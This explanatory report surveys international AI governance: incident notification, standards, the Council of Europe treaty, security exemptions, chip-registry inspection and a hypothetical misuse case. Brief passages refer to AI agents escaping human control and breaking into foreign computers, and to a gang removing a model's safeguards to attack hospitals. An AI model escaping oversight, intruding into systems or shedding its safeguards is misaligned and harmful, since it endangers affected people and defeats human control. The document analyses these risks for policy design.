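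The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, has parts of an international system for reporting AI risks. Its monitor collects press reports of AI incidents, and in 2025 it published a common format for describing them. It also publishes companies' accounts of how they follow a voluntary code agreed by the G7 countries in 2023. About twenty organizations took part in the first round in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The OECD doesn't verify these accounts, and periodic reports are too slow to warn anyone about an AI agent that has just escaped human control.

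Nuclear safety provides a better precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until radiation had set off alarms in Sweden. That September, states adopted a convention that requires governments to notify affected countries at once of an accident that could spread significant radiation across borders. It lets each state decide whether to report nuclear weapons accidents, which probably made it easier for the nuclear powers to accept.

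An AI convention could similarly require states to give warning within a day if an AI agent breaks into foreign computers or thieves steal the weights of a dangerous model. States would have to define these incidents precisely and make companies report them to national authorities. Outsiders would also find these incidents harder to detect than Chernobyl. A victim of an AI intrusion may find traces in its logs without knowing that an AI left them or which company was running it.

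The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September would cover only those two countries, though they are the most important ones. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes the result more cautiously, as an agreement to discuss a notification mechanism.

### Standards and the first AI treaty

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee that includes American and Chinese experts. One standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organization should manage its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify compliance. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It covers a company's management process, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model. ISO standards typically take about three years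 to write.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. They must also address risks from private companies, but each party can choose how.

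A conference of the parties is to oversee the treaty and discuss the reports they submit, but it has no inspectors and can't impose fines. The treaty generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, except for tests that could interfere with human rights or democracy. The 2026 break-ins might fall within that exception if the agents exposed people's private data.

### What security exemptions remove

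Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention, a party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. This exemption is broader than the one in the EU AI Act, which includes the word "exclusively". The convention does not cover national defense at all.

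A government could exempt a surveillance system from the treaty by giving it to an intelligence service, as it could under the EU law. It could also treat its tests of models' hacking skills as a security activity and leave them out of its reports to the other parties. Those parties might then learn a lot about automated welfare decisions but nothing about the capabilities that worry them most.

Trade law has a similar exemption. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A state may also take action it considers necessary to protect those interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

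Governments disagreed for decades about whether anyone could review such a claim. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled on this in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Central Asia. Russia argued that the panel couldn't judge its security measures. The panel held that it could determine whether an emergency existed and whether the measures were plausibly connected to the security interest. It ruled for Russia because relations between the two countries had become an emergency after the events of 2014.

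The ruling would leave the United States a reasonable defense of its AI chip controls. Chip exports can indirectly supply a foreign military, so the United States might not have to prove an emergency in its relations with China. Trade in online services falls under a separate agreement with a similar exemption, but a blanket ban on foreign chatbots would be harder to justify as a limit on military supplies.

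Even a successful complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) might achieve little. China challenged US chip export controls there in December 2022, and the United States answered that the WTO could not review national security decisions. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. The United States did this after panels in 2022 rejected its security justification for steel and aluminum tariffs.

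These exemptions make the agreements possible, since few governments would sign a treaty that exposed their military secrets. But the exemptions also remove weapons, classified tests and chip controls from cooperation, and those are the subjects on which rival states most need reassurance.

### Nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare what they have, and inspectors compare the declarations with measurements, seals and camera footage. The agency reports suspected violations to its 35-member board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the agency can't impose penalties itself.

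Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can miss a secret nuclear program, as they did in Iran until an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002. The inspectors then confirmed violations, which led to UN sanctions and, in 2015, to an agreement for closer monitoring. The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

AI inspectors would also need something to count, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry of advanced chips, with random audits to catch diversion. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 5% of them. If inspectors check 60 chips chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 0.1% are missing, the same check has a 6% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need to check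 about 3,000 chips to reach 95%. But that 0.1% is 1,000 chips, which would exceed the threshold in the November 2026 US rule on data centers if they were Nvidia H200s.

Inspectors could do some of this remotely by sending a coded challenge to a chip and timing the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is probably no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A slow reply is less informative because network congestion can also cause it.

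Counting chips doesn't prevent models from being copied. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Unlike stealing uranium, copying a model leaves the original in place. Training also becomes more efficient over time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years, and an agency that monitors only runs above 10²⁶ would miss it.

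The hardest problem is getting permission to inspect. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily and at selected civilian sites. The leading AI developers are in two of those countries, the United States and China. Under an exact copy of the nuclear system, inspectors would examine most countries closely but have little right to enter the leading developers' laboratories.

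The same five states can veto action by the Security Council. The Council held its first formal AI meeting in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Its September 2026 session was the first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). France called for common rules under the UN. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, Xinhua reported. The United States rejected international AI controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), while China favored shared global governance. A binding resolution on frontier models seems unlikely with the permanent members this far apart.

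A narrower measure is more likely to succeed. At the same meeting, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. International law already forbids most of this. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits its member states from developing such weapons, and Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all states to outlaw their development by private groups. The Council could ask governments to explain how they apply that duty to AI developers, without creating a new agency.

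### Audits of aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, sets minimum safety standards and audits the national authorities that license airlines, pilots and aircraft. It publishes each country's results and flags serious safety concerns.

In 2015 ICAO flagged Thailand because its regulator had not properly certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which blocked new Thai services there. Thailand reorganized its regulator and recertified its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. The pressure came from countries that controlled access to their airspace, since ICAO had no power to ground Thai aircraft.

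The aviation system works because countries have agreed on standards, each has a regulator that can be audited, and other countries can refuse its flights. Only some of these conditions exist for AI. The EU has a regulator and a market large enough to matter, and China has a compulsory filing system. The United States has voluntary testing agreements, state laws and a classified threshold that an auditor probably couldn't read. Countries also haven't agreed on a minimum standard for judging any of these regulatory systems.

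Auditing governments would be less intrusive than inspecting laboratories, because an auditor wouldn't need access to model weights to ask whether a regulator can obtain incident logs, how many qualified testers it employs and whether it has ever rejected a company's safety plan.

### Peer review of financial rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering but is not based on a treaty. Experts from other governments review how well each country's laws work in practice. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, directly or through regional bodies.

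The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. Banks tend to check customers in those countries more carefully or avoid the countries altogether, though they aren't required to leave. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's economic output.

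The penalty is much weaker against a financial superpower. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for failing to identify the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting under it.

The nearest equivalent in AI would be access to chips and cloud computing. If the main suppliers refused to sell large numbers of chips to countries without adequate safety rules, most governments would have a strong reason to adopt such rules. But suppliers would have to give up sales, and the restriction would put little pressure on the United States, which is home to the leading chip designers. It would also put less pressure on China as Chinese chipmakers improve.

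### New agency or existing bodies?

Belfield's paper describes four institutions that could reinforce one another. National regulators would require risk assessments before the largest training runs and tests before release. An International AI Agency would set common standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would sell advanced chips in large quantities only to states that met the agency's standards. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models together in a public-private project with tight security.

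The chip agreement is the most distinctive part, because it gives states a reason to accept monitoring. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain each depend on one to three companies, all in allied countries, while comparable nuclear goods have 6 to 59 manufacturers. He admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling, treat states unequally, as the NPT does, and risk more tension with China. He also expects the process to take years or decades. The IAEA had existed for more than a decade before states agreed on its model inspection system in the early 1970s.

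Events since 2024 have supported some of the plan's early steps and undermined others. Government institutes began testing frontier models, but the United States moved part of this work into classified channels. The US government also agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in exchange for a share of the price, and it is hard to use chips as a reward for safety if a country can simply buy them.

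Belfield thought an agency of American allies that excluded China was more likely than one that included it. China has since founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which launched in July 2026 with headquarters in Shanghai, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the organization has 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, and operates outside the UN. If each bloc certifies its own members, they could end up with competing standards and no way to check each other.

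*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, finds widespread doubt about copying the IAEA. Critics point to the speed of AI development, the role of private companies and the lack of agreement on the risks. Many of the works predict several overlapping institutions or recommend combining features of old ones. But one of them, a study of nuclear verification, argues that AI verification could become manageable if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early.

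For science, tests and standards, extending existing bodies is quicker than creating new ones and probably good enough. The UN panel could negotiate access to companies' incident records, and the institutes could offer to test models for countries without their own laboratories. But with many bodies, governments can choose the least demanding one, and companies may have to answer similar questions several times. For verification, states would have to create new authority, because no existing body has the authority to enter an AI data center. They could give it to a new agency or an existing one.

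### A model released in one country and misused in another

Suppose an American company releases an open-weight model that is very good at breaking into networks. A criminal gang in Brazil downloads it, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a group of hospitals in São Paulo. Brazil needs several kinds of help, and its options for each vary greatly.

| What Brazil needs | Who can act | Where authority runs out |
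|---|---|---|
| To catch the gang | Brazilian police, with help from other members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, including the US | Suspects may move to a country that won't cooperate |
| Advance warning | The developer or US agencies | Neither has a specific treaty duty to warn Brazil |
| The developer's test records | US authorities or a court | No international investigator can demand them |
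| An independent test | Anyone able to run the model; a foreign institute if it agrees | No institute has a duty to help |
| To stop distribution | Hosting sites and possibly the US government | Nobody can recall copies already downloaded |
| Compensation | Brazilian or American courts | Brazil may struggle to prove fault or enforce a judgment abroad |

Police cooperation is the strongest part, because hacking is a crime in both countries, which already have a treaty for exchanging evidence. The main gap concerns the developer. The August framework doesn't cover open models, so the US government may never have tested this one. California could require a report if the attack met its definition of a critical safety incident, but the report would go to state officials.

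International law places some responsibility on the United States. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Brazil would have to show that American officials knew enough about the danger and that this duty covers the release of software. The court could hear the case only if the United States consented, and the United States could veto any action by the Security Council.

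If the hospitals were in Germany, the European Commission could use the AI Act to demand the developer's records and order the model off the EU market, provided the model qualified as one with systemic risk. Brazil could restrict the model at home, but a developer with no office or assets there might ignore its requests for records. If the gang had used a model on the developer's servers, the developer could have closed the gang's accounts and kept a record of what the gang did.

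Under aviation rules, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries that designed and built the aircraft may send representatives and must supply relevant information on request. A preliminary report is due within 30 days. Under a similar rule for AI, Brazil would lead, the US government would obtain the company's test records, and investigators would share safety lessons without publishing the attack method. The United States would first need a domestic law that let it demand those records.
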